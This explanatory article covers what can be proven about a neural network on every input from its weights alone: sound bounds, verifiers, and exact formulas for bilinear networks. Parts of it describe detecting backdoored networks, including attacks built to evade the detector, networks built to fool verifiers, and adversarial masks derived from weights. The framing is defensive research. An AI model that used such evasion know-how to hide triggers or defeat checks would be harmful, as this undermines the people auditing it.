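# What weight-only analysis can certify about a network's behaviour on every input

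## What does it mean to certify a network on every input from its weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. The arithmetic uses a large table of constants, called *weights* or parameters, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The weights and the architecture (the order of the operations) describe the function completely, but it is harder to get useful facts from that description. The facts people most want concern every possible input: that a controller never reacts wildly to a tiny change in a sensor reading, that a language model has no hidden trigger, or that a small network does the same job as the large one it replaces. To certify a network from its weights is to prove such a fact by analysing the weights themselves, without relying on a sample of the network's outputs.

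### Layers, lengths and attention

Most networks are stacks of *layers*. A layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and multiplies it by a *weight matrix*, a grid in which each row contains the weights for one weighted sum of the inputs. It usually adds a constant to each sum, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result separately. Work on verification usually uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number the layer outputs is the value of one *neuron*.

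*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses an example network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The output is their sum. The first weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the second is the single row (1, 1). For the input (0.5, 0.5), the hidden neurons compute 1 and 0, so the network outputs 1.

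To compare two outputs, we need a way to measure the distance between them. The *norm*, or length, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5. The distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. People who study image classifiers often prefer the maximum norm, which is the largest entry, ignoring sign. If two images are within 0.01 of each other in the maximum norm, no pixel differs by more than 0.01.

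A program splits a language model's input text into *tokens*, pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An *embedding* matrix, with one row per vocabulary entry, converts each token to a vector. *Attention* layers move information between positions. An attention layer scores each position against itself and the earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer then adds to each position the weighted average of transformed vectors from the positions it scored. A network built around attention is a *transformer*. It ends by computing one number per vocabulary entry and outputs the token with the largest number. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a very small transformer, with a single attention layer, to output the largest of four integers between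 0 and 63. Each integer is a token, embedded as a vector of 32 numbers. The trained model's attention gives much more weight to larger integers, and the layer copies whatever it attends to. Average accuracy across 151 training runs was 99.92%.

### The three parts of a universal claim

Suppose somebody looks at the weights of a network f and announces that it "basically computes" some simpler function g. To be capable of truth or falsehood on every input, the announcement needs three parts: a property (here, that f and g agree), a domain X of inputs, and a tolerance t for how much disagreement is allowed. Written out, the claim is

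for every x in X, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ t.

Here g may be a formula, a constant, a short program or a second network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses a more general form, in which any property of the output can follow "for all x in X" and the tolerance is part of that property.

The toy network shows why each part of the claim matters. Let g be the formula 2x₁, and let both inputs range from 0 to 1. The gap between network and formula is then ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is never more than 1, so the claim holds with t = 1. With t = 0.5 it is false, because at (0, 1) the network outputs 1 and the formula gives 0. If we keep only the inputs where x₁ is at least x₂, the network matches the formula exactly. If we instead allow all pairs of real numbers, the claim is false for every t, because at (−k, 0) the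 network outputs 0 and the formula gives −2k, and k can be arbitrarily large. Whether "the network computes 2x₁" is exactly true, approximately true or false therefore depends on the domain and the tolerance, which the sentence doesn't state. The domain must be specified for language models too, since "every input" could mean every token sequence or every vector.

### Why tests cannot prove it and one failure can refute it

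A test covers one input, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out, and a domain usually holds far more inputs than anyone can try. If it contains a continuum of vectors, no finite set of tests touches more than a sliver of it. The worry is easy to make concrete. Take a network with one input and add to its output the quantity

c · [ReLU(x − a + w) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − w)].

This function is a spike that equals zero everywhere except within a distance w of the point a, where it rises to a height of c·w. For any finite list of tests, we can choose a and w so that the spike falls between the test points, and then choose c to make it as tall as we like. Adding the spike to a network leaves its output unchanged on every test but changes its output at a by c·w. The two networks have different weights, so analysing the weights could detect a difference that the tests miss.

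Refuting a universal claim is much easier than proving one. It takes only one *counterexample*, an input in the domain on which the network exceeds the tolerance, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

Small finite domains are an exception. The four-integer transformer has only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and Gross and colleagues ran every one. That run is itself a proof, and it treats the network as a black box. But this method scales badly, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of length four.

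Random testing can provide evidence that failures are rare. If a network matches its description except on one input in a million, where it is off by 1, its average-case error is 0.000001 and its worst-case error is 1. Ten thousand random tests will miss the flaw 99% of the time, and a million will miss it more than a third of the time. It takes about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So three million clean tests are decent evidence that failures are rarer than one in a million for inputs drawn the way the tests were drawn, but they can't establish that there are no failures.

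Whether a rare flaw matters depends on where later inputs come from. A system that handles a billion requests will hit a one-in-a-million flaw about a thousand times, and someone who searches for the flaw may hit it every time. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, starts from the problem that training mostly improves average behaviour, while some failures must never happen even once and may not appear in billions of samples. The talk *Low probability estimation*, hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, adds that a tiny probability can rise a lot when the inputs change, so people who care about very rare events really care about the worst case.

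### Four things people get out of weights

Statements derived from weights alone vary widely in strength. They can be exact formulas, sound bounds, estimates of averages or mere predictions. The weak ones are easy to mistake for strong ones because both begin with "from the weights, we can see that".

An *exact formula* is the strongest certificate. Without its ReLUs, the toy network is just two matrix multiplications. The row (1, 1) times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (2, 0), so this version outputs exactly 2x₁ on every pair of real numbers. Other networks built only from additions and multiplications can also be multiplied out into an exact formula.

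A *sound bound* is a limit that the network certainly respects, though it may be loose. Without the ReLUs, and with both inputs between −1 and 1, the true output range is −2 to 2. Interval propagation, the method that takes the least computation, carries a lowest and a highest value through each layer. This puts each hidden number between −2 and 2, and their sum between −4 and 4. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use this case to show that the bound is loose because the method treats the two hidden numbers as independent, although x₂ enters them with opposite signs and cancels in the sum. With the ReLUs back in and inputs between 0 and 1, Athavale and colleagues apply a more sophisticated method that keeps track of shared inputs, and get a range of 0 to 3. The true range is 0 to 2. Their bound proves that the output never exceeds 3, but it can't be used to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5, which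 is also true.

An *estimate of an average* needs a distribution of inputs in place of a domain. Suppose the toy network's two inputs are drawn independently from the standard bell curve. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each follow a bell curve with variance 2, and the ReLU of such a number averages 1/√π. The mean output is therefore 2/√π, or about 1.13, which we can calculate without running the network. In deeper networks the numbers stop following a bell curve after the first ReLU. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) compensates by carrying correction terms from layer to layer. Its accuracy theorem averages over random draws of the weights, so the estimate could still be bad for a particular network. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that such estimators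 chain together heuristic assumptions, for instance that two quantities are independent, without necessarily having a rigorous justification. Even a perfect average rules out very little, since the toy network averages about 1.13 on these inputs and can still output a million.

That leaves *mere prediction*, where a system looks at the weights and gives an answer that is often right. The clearest case is *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), which fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to take another network's weight matrices as input. The target networks were one-layer transformers of about 2,000 weights that sort four-token sequences into ten classes. When the language model first tried to reproduce a full block of the target's arithmetic in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%. The cause was a shortcut. The block adds its result to its own input,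 and a classifier that uses only that input, without the block's weights, scores 45.1%. When the language model did only the matrix multiplications, in five passes per run of the target, and ordinary code did the rest, accuracy rose to 99.0% on transformers it had not seen in training.

They next tested the method on backdoors, hidden triggers that force an output of the attacker's choosing. They trained the model to answer questions about odd-looking weights, using networks with harmless defects but no backdoors, and then scored 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. For triggers in the first position, the AUROC was 0.93, which means that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one 93% of the time. At the setting that caught 94% of the backdoors, the method also flagged 20% of the clean networks. The AUROC fell to 0.81 on a mixture that included attacks designed to evade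 detection, and to 0.74 for triggers that mostly bypass the attention pathway. One backdoor changed the weights so little that its network scored −56.5, compared with −55.5 for a typical clean network.

These numbers are impressive for a method that never runs the target on a trigger, but they don't certify anything. "This network has no backdoor" is a claim about every input, and the score comes with no argument that a sceptic could check. The only reason to trust it is the method's record on a hundred other networks, so the problem with finite testing remains, with a finite sample of networks in place of a finite sample of inputs.

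General-purpose models show the same gap without special training. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools. Its local arithmetic was good, and it worked out that one network had stopped after about three training updates. It was much less reliable at identifying what the networks were for. It described a classifier of satellite images, 99.57% accurate, as a classifier of animal photos, with 70% confidence, and it labelled the output for trees "frog". When Ahmed shuffled the order of the output labels on a network trained on a famous dataset, the model still found which outputs belonged together, but it got all nine of the class pairs it interpreted wrong because it assumed the usual order. Most of these were single runs, and tools might well have helped.

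Language models can still be useful for certification. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model directly writes the weights of a small decision-making network, and separate software calculates the probability that the network meets a stated requirement in a formal model of its environment. If the probability is too low, the language model receives the result and tries again. The guarantee comes from the checking software, so the language model's guesses don't need to be reliable.

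### Certificates, soundness and completeness

A *certificate* is an argument for a universal claim that someone else can check. A *verifier* is software that looks for certificates. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a verifier can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if the claim holds whenever it answers "true", and *complete* if it answers "true" whenever the claim holds. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. As Szász and colleagues note, a program that searches for counterexamples for an hour and answers "true" if it finds none is complete. It is not sound, because it may have missed a counterexample.

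Safety requires soundness, even though this leads to false alarms. A method that uses loose bounds may propose a counterexample that the bounds allow but the network can't produce. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that running the proposed input through the network shows whether the alarm is false. If it is, the verifier can split the problem into cases. In the toy network, the output is exactly 2x₁ when x₁ is at least x₂, and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. Neither exceeds 2 when the inputs stay between 0 and 1, so splitting tightens the loose limit of 3 to the exact limit of 2. This procedure, called *branch and bound*, can give complete answers for ReLU networks, but the number of cases may double with each neuron.

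A certification method can be sound on paper while the code that implements it is not. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published certifier meant to confirm that small changes to an image could not alter its classification. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, two changes that cancel out. The certifier's internal calculation went wrong, and it reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and safe from changes up to a certain size. The researchers then constructed changes of that size that fooled the classifier on 8,682 of the images certified as safe. The field now tests for this sort of bug. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*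 (2025), one of the contest's benchmarks consists entirely of false claims, some with counterexamples placed where standard searches struggle to find them, so a verifier that reports a proof of any of them has probably malfunctioned.

Verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round, and the result of rounding depends on the order of operations. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 in one order and 1 in another. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour flips when they detect such details of the hardware or software, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. A proof from the weights is therefore about the ideal function, and extending it to the program that runs takes a further argument about the arithmetic.

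### One neighbourhood or the whole domain

Most certificates in the literature cover very small domains. The standard property is *local robustness*, which means that every input within a small distance ε of one particular input gets the same classification. This is a universal claim, since it covers infinitely many vectors, but it does not cover inputs outside that ball.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten copies of a digit classifier that differed only in their random seed, and tried to certify 100 test images on each, with ε = 0.007 in the maximum norm. Accuracy barely varied, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but the share of images they could certify varied widely, with a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points. An image without a certificate may have a real counterexample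 nearby, or the verifier may have reached its five-minute limit. Even if all 100 images were certified, their neighbourhoods would fill less than one part in 10¹⁴⁵⁰ of the space of 784-pixel images, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1. Most of that space is static, but it also contains every handwritten digit that was not among the hundred.

A *global* claim covers the whole domain. Fukuda and colleagues call a network with numerical outputs globally robust if, for every pair of inputs in a given box that differ by at most ε, the outputs differ by at most δ. This suits a controller, whose commands should not jump when its sensor readings change slightly. A classifier that uses more than one label on a connected domain cannot give every pair of nearby inputs the same label, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Athavale and colleagues therefore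 require the labels to agree only when the network is highly confident about both inputs.

Tobler and colleagues use a global bound to issue local certificates. They use the weights to compute a single limit on how fast the gap between any two class scores can change anywhere in the input space. They can then certify each new output by quickly checking that its winning margin is too big for an input change of size ε to erase.

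Proving a global property outright takes much more computation, because the verifier must reason about two runs of the network together. Athavale and colleagues report that the best earlier method for their confidence-based property could handle 15 ReLU neurons, when local verifiers already handled thousands. Their method handles 500.

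## Which networks have weights that multiply out into an exact formula?

If a network's layers only add and multiply, we can multiply it out by substituting each layer's formula into the next and collecting terms until the output is one exact expression in the inputs. That expression may have a handful of coefficients or more than any computer could store, so we can't always write it out.

### Linear networks

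A network without nonlinear functions multiplies its input by one matrix after another. Since W₃(W₂(W₁x)) equals (W₃W₂W₁)x, any number of such layers reduces to a single matrix, which is how the toy network without its ReLUs became 2x₁. This also works for layers that add constants if we append a 1 to the input and give each matrix an extra column for the constants.

We can check many claims about every input from the single matrix. The network outputs zero on every input exactly when the matrix is zero, and standard software can compute the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. But linear networks can't do much. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025), a linear model reached 23% accuracy on photographs of house-number digits, while a ReLU network with one hidden layer reached 85.7%.

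In many networks, each layer adds its output to its input and passes the sum to the next layer. Two linear layers of this kind compute (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x, where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. The product expands to I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁, with one term for each path through the network. The entries of W₂W₁, called *virtual weights*, give how strongly each entry of x affects each entry of layer 2's output through layer 1.

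### Attention-only transformers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applies this expansion to small transformers that have attention layers but no feed-forward layers (the weighted sums and nonlinear functions of an ordinary network). These transformers also have no normalisation, a rescaling step between layers.

A transformer with no layers has only an embedding matrix W_E, which turns the current token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix W_U, which turns that vector into a score for each possible next token. The product W_U W_E is a table of each current token's effect on each next-token score. Deeper transformers keep this term as their *direct path*, and it often stores pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

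An attention layer consists of several *heads* that work side by side and add their results together. Each head contributes two more tables, both products of weight matrices:

- The *OV circuit*, W_U W_O W_V W_E, gives the effect on every next-token score of attending to a given token. It describes what the head copies.
- The *QK circuit*, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, gives a score for attending from one token to another. It describes where the head's attention goes.

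If we ignore information about position, a one-layer model computes its next-token scores at position i as

W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ_heads Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_U W_O W_V W_E) tⱼ,

where tⱼ marks which token is at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j.

Everything here is a fixed product of weights except A, which comes from applying softmax to the QK scores. Softmax takes exponentials and divides by their sum, so it can't be written as a matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we run the model on a text and hold the resulting A fixed, the model's output scores become a linear function of the tokens. This function is correct only for texts that produce the same A.

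The two tables still support some statements about every input. Attention shares are positive and add up to one, so a head's contribution to a next-token score always lies between the smallest and largest entries in that token's row of the OV table. The split between the tables also forces certain mistakes. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because where it attends can't depend on the word it will promote. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

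With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. A second layer complicates the formula because its heads can take the outputs of first-layer heads as input. The second layer's QK scores then contain the first layer's attention shares, which puts one softmax inside another.

### The bilinear layer

A *bilinear layer* gets its nonlinearity from multiplication, so it stays within ordinary algebra. Two matrices L and R each turn the input x into a list of hidden numbers. The layer multiplies the lists entry by entry, and a third matrix D mixes the products:

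f(x) = D((Lx) * (Rx)).

Most current language models use *gated* layers, which have the same form except that one of the two lists first passes through a nonlinear function. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies what removing that function makes possible.

Hidden number h is the product of two weighted sums, (Σⱼ Lₕⱼxⱼ)(Σₖ Rₕₖxₖ), which expands to Σⱼₖ LₕⱼRₕₖ xⱼxₖ. Mixing with D gives output i:

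fᵢ(x) = Σⱼₖ Bᵢⱼₖ xⱼxₖ, where Bᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ DᵢₕLₕⱼRₕₖ.

Each output is therefore a weighted sum over pairs of input coordinates, and this holds for every x.

The smallest interesting case has two inputs and one hidden number, with L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and D = 1. It computes f(x) = x₁·x₂. The grid of coefficients has a 1 in row 1, column 2 and zeros elsewhere. Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, we could move the 1 to row 2, column 1, or put ½ in both places, without changing the function.

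Any square grid B is the sum of a symmetric part, (B + Bᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (B − Bᵀ)/2, where Bᵀ is B with rows and columns swapped. In the antisymmetric part, the coefficient of xⱼxₖ is minus the coefficient of xₖxⱼ, so the two terms cancel on every input and only the symmetric part affects the output. Pearce and colleagues call the grid an *interaction matrix* and always work with its symmetric form, Q.

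For x₁·x₂,

Q = [0, ½; ½, 0],

with zeros on the diagonal and ½ off it.

An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its *eigenvalue* is the stretch factor. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can be chosen perpendicular to each other and of length 1, and then

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²,

where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of vᵢ. The output becomes a sum of squares with no cross terms. Our Q has eigenvalue ½ in the direction (1, 1)/√2 and eigenvalue −½ in the direction (1, −1)/√2, which gives

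x₁x₂ = ½·((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½·((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

On a vector of length 1, the two squares add up to 1, so f lies between −½ and ½. The limit of ½ on |f| is tight, since f equals ½ at (1, 1)/√2. For vectors of length r the limit is r²/2, so no single number bounds f on all real inputs.

The grid has to be symmetrised before its eigenvalues can be used to summarise f. Both eigenvalues of the original grid, with its single 1, are zero, which would wrongly suggest that f is always zero.

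A network with several outputs has one interaction matrix for each, and a weighted sum of those matrices describes the same weighted sum of outputs. Pearce and colleagues use this to get an interaction matrix for each digit in an image classifier, and find that each matrix has only a few large eigenvalues.

Constants can be handled by adding an entry fixed at 1 to the input. If the layer computes (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1), the formula is x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ + 1, which we can write as a 3 × 3 interaction matrix applied to (1, x₁, x₂). The largest eigenvalue of that matrix is 3/2. When (x₁, x₂) has length at most 1, the extended vector has squared length at most 2, so the output is at most 3/2 × 2 = 3. The true maximum is about 2.91. The eigenvalue bound is sound but no longer exact, because it also covers vectors whose first entry isn't 1. Finding the exact maximum of a known formula can be far harder for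 larger networks.

### Stacks of bilinear layers

Suppose a first bilinear layer computes x₁x₂ and x₁², and a second multiplies them to get x₁³x₂. The *degree* of a polynomial is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in one term, counting repeats, so the second layer has raised the degree from 2 to 4. Each further bilinear layer doubles it, so L layers reach degree 2ᴸ. Dooms and colleagues note that a stack without constants contains only terms of exactly that degree, which hurts generalisation because real problems often depend on lower-degree terms. Appending a constant 1 to the input restores those terms.

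The multiplied-out formula soon becomes too big to write down. A single bilinear layer in Pearce and colleagues' small language model, with vectors of 512 numbers and 2,048 hidden numbers, has about 3 million weights but 134 million coefficients. Dooms and colleagues' main model has three bilinear layers on vectors of 256 numbers, so its outputs have degree 8. A full grid of coefficients for one output would have 257⁸ entries (about 2 × 10¹⁹), or about 5 × 10¹⁴ after merging terms that differ only in the order of their factors. Three layers of that width have only about 400,000 weights.

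The solution is to leave the big array, the *weight tensor*, in factored form. The factors are the small arrays of the separate layers, joined in a tree. Each layer's output feeds two branches of the layer above, and all branches at the same depth share the same array. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that storage then grows in proportion to the number of layers, although the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the degree. Some facts about the whole tensor can still be computed from the factors, including a measure of how similar two networks are.

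Other facts about a network cannot be read from its layers separately, even when each layer is analysed exactly. Let the first layer compute y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂² and y₃ = x₁x₂, and let the second compute y₁y₂ − y₃². The output is x₁²x₂² − x₁²x₂², which is zero on every input, yet the second layer's interaction matrix has eigenvalues ½, −½ and −1. Those eigenvalues describe what the second layer would do to any vector y, but the first layer only produces vectors in which y₁y₂ equals y₃².

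In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) try to decompose a network with several layers by starting from an output direction, finding the top layer's eigenvectors, and treating each of these as an output direction for the layer below. The result is equivalent to the original network, but the number of eigenvectors multiplies with each layer. With vectors of 300 numbers, two layers can give 90,000 input-level eigenvectors for each digit. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect this decomposition to be of little use by itself for realistic models.

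Attention can also be made polynomial. *Bilinear attention* drops softmax, computes two sets of attention scores with separate weights, and multiplies them entry by entry. Suppose each token's vector is a single number, x₁ for an earlier token and x₂ for the current one, and all the weights are 1. Both scores are then x₁x₂, their product is x₁²x₂², and multiplying by the copied value x₁ gives x₁³x₂², which has degree 5. Stacking layers multiplies their degrees, so the two-layer attention-only model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained, with about 2.9 million weights, has degree 25. A block with one bilinear attention layer and one bilinear feed-forward layer has degree 10, and twelve such blocks would have degree 10¹².

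### What breaks exactness

The ReLU is not a polynomial, because it is zero on all negative numbers, and a polynomial in one variable that is zero at infinitely many points is zero everywhere. Splitting a ReLU network into cases, as branch and bound does, still gives an exact description, but as a long list of linear formulas instead of a single formula.

The smooth functions in gated layers cause the same problem. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that a feed-forward layer with a nonlinear activation has no counterpart to the bilinear tensor. We can still stack the layer's three weight matrices into a three-dimensional array, but only as a storage format, because running the layer never multiplies along the third dimension.

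Softmax doesn't multiply out into an exact formula because it uses an exponential and a division. We can approximate the exponential by cutting off its series 1 + z + z²/2 + … at some degree p. According to *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026), computing the degree-p term exactly in the usual fast form takes about dᵖ numbers per token for vectors of length d. For d = 64, that is 4,096 numbers at degree 2 and nearly 17 million at degree 4.

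Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size, which brings in a square root and a division. Dooms and colleagues instead divide by an average that stays constant after training, so they can fold it into the neighbouring matrix without any loss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues divide all the final vectors of a text by one number, computed from the first token. The model is then no longer a polynomial, but dividing every next-token score by the same positive number can't change which score is highest. The final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, doesn't change which is highest either.

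One nonlinear component is enough to lose the exact formula, even when it hardly affects accuracy. *Reading Why* (2026) replaced the bilinear feed-forward layer of a small text classifier with one that uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.1%. The researchers also split each score into contributions from individual words by adding up slopes along a path to the input. For the original polynomial model, a finite sum gives these contributions exactly. With GELU, a 256-step sum differed from the true score by a median of 0.004 and by 6 in the worst case.

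### How much performance do polynomial networks give up?

An exact formula has limited value if nobody wants to use the network, so it matters how much these substitutions hurt performance. For feed-forward layers, the effect looks small. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer language models with about 30 million weights on a collection of simple stories. After the same number of passes over the data, the bilinear model had a loss (average prediction penalty) of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gated layer that many current models use. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same, at 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

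On house-number images, Dooms and colleagues' ReLU networks were more accurate than their bilinear networks at every depth, by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points, although they describe the accuracy as equal. With four layers, the bilinear network reached 86.5% and the ReLU network 88.0%. The ReLU networks also benefited from longer training, while the bilinear ones sometimes did not.

The survey of tensor methods treats the need to train from scratch as a practical obstacle, because deployed language models use gated layers. Pearce and colleagues offer a partial answer by modifying an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. The nonlinear function in its SwiGLU layers has a parameter β and becomes linear at β = 0. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended up about 0.05 above that of a copy trained further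 without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. They had tried only one schedule.

Replacing softmax attention is more contentious. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that transformers with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention perform comparably to standard ones on language, though they concede that nobody will adopt such models at scale if they perform worse. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) reproduces an evaluation of related models that also replace softmax with simpler functions. These matched softmax models on tests of linguistic proficiency but consistently did worse on retrieval, where a model must find a particular item in its context.

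A plausible reason for that weakness in bilinear attention is that each head can produce only a limited range of attention patterns. Before the model masks out later positions, a head that uses vectors of length 64 can only produce mixtures of at most 64² = 4,096 basic patterns for a given text. This makes it hard to single out any one position in a text of 100,000 tokens. Softmax attention has no such limit. One workaround is to combine second-degree polynomial attention with a separate attention mechanism for nearby tokens. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* reports that a model called BASED achieved state-of-the-art language modelling this way.

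Small comparisons can also make softmax attention look worse than it is. In *Reading Why*, switching to softmax attention cut accuracy from 79.0% to 65.7%, but the softmax version lacked its usual normalisation and used a learning rate that hadn't been tuned for it, so the researchers draw no conclusion about softmax. The evidence so far suggests that bilinear feed-forward layers perform slightly worse in models of up to about a billion weights. It is still unclear how bilinear attention affects performance, or how either change affects the largest models.

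### An exact formula for one input at a time

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for a standard transformer, but one that depends on the input. The method runs the model on an input X and records everything that makes it nonlinear: the attention shares, the normalisation factors, and, for each hidden number z with activation function φ, the ratio φ(z)/z. With these held fixed, every component is linear, so the whole transformer becomes one linear operator T_X (plus a constant, if the model has added constants) that reproduces the model's output on X exactly. This extends the trick of freezing attention patterns to all parts of the network.

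The method amounts to freezing x₂ at 2 when it is applied to x₁·x₂ at the input (3, 2), which gives the formula 2x₁. This formula correctly gives 6 at (3, 2), but it also gives 6 at (3, 5), where the true value is 15. Freezing x₁ at 3 instead gives 3x₂, which is also exact at (3, 2) and wrong at some other inputs. Infinitely many linear formulas agree with a function at a single point, and Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some of their linearisations, including φ(z)/z, for simplicity.

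The operator captures some of the model's behaviour near X. Atad and colleagues averaged the operators from three examples of a relation, such as the one between professions and workplaces, and used the average to predict a one-billion-weight model's answers on new examples. The averaged operator beat an earlier linear method on most relations, but both were close to guessing on some, such as the typical age for an occupation. The operator is also large, with L²D² entries for L tokens with vectors of length D, and the experiments stopped at models of a billion weights and moderate text lengths.

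They also prove a bound for a changed input X + ε:

‖T_X(X + ε) − F(X + ε)‖ ≤ ‖T_X‖·‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖,

where F is the transformer and ‖T_X‖ is the largest factor by which the operator stretches a vector. This is of little help for certification, because the last term is the change in the network's own output, which is what a certificate would need to limit. Someone who simply guessed that the output stays at F(X) would have an error equal to that last term alone, so the bound can never guarantee that the operator does better than this guess. In the example, moving from (3, 2) to (3, 3) changes the true value from 6 to 9. The frozen formula 2x₁ is off by 3, and the bound allows an error of 5.

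## What has reading exact weights shown about trained models?

Pearce and colleagues tested whether people can learn anything from an exact formula, using trained image classifiers and language models with bilinear layers. Every output in these models has an interaction matrix, which they could decompose without running the model.

### Strokes, trouser legs and stray pixels

"Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability" studies image classifiers that turn 784 pixels into 512 numbers, apply one bilinear layer and output ten scores, one per class. The paper computes the eigenvectors of each class's interaction matrix and maps them back to pixels, so that each can be viewed as an image. An eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ adds λ(v·x)² to the class score for input x. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different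 positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative ones mostly respond to shapes that rule out a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For trousers, the top eigenvector responds to the gap between the legs. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a rule from a public challenge, which asked people to find the hidden rule behind an image classifier. The classifier answered "true" when a picture resembled one particular image of a 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on the same rule and found one eigenvalue of 0.19, with the others at 0.04 or less in size. The eigenvector v for the largest eigenvalue was the target image. The square of v·x is large whether the input x matches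 v or its negative, which explains both halves of the rule. This was an easier version of the problem, because the method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

The pictures also revealed a flaw that did not show up in test accuracy. When the researchers trained without added noise, the top eigenvectors relied on isolated pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. Adding random noise to the training images gave eigenvectors that looked like pen strokes. Across five noise levels, from none to heavy distortion, test accuracy was 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2%, so the model that relied on stray pixels was more accurate than the one trained with the heaviest noise. According to the paper's main text, noise reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in its appendix show that noise increases the number and weight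 decay (a penalty on large weights) reduces it. The measurements are probably more reliable.

### Attacks built without running the model

If a classifier's weights show which patterns it responds to, they should also show how to fool it. Pearce and colleagues used the weights to build *adversarial masks* without any training or runs of the model. These masks are fixed patterns that push a picture towards the wrong class when added to it.

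A mask for the digit 3 made from one of its top eigenvectors would also raise other digits' scores, because the eigenvectors of different digits overlap. Suppose 3 has the eigenvector (1, 0) and another digit has (0.6, 0.8). A mask along (1, 0) has an overlap of 0.6 with the second eigenvector, while the mask (1, −0.75) has an overlap of 1 with the first and exactly 0 with the second. Pearce and colleagues did the same calculation with the top ten positive eigenvectors, using a matrix operation called the pseudoinverse, and the resulting mask doesn't look like a 3.

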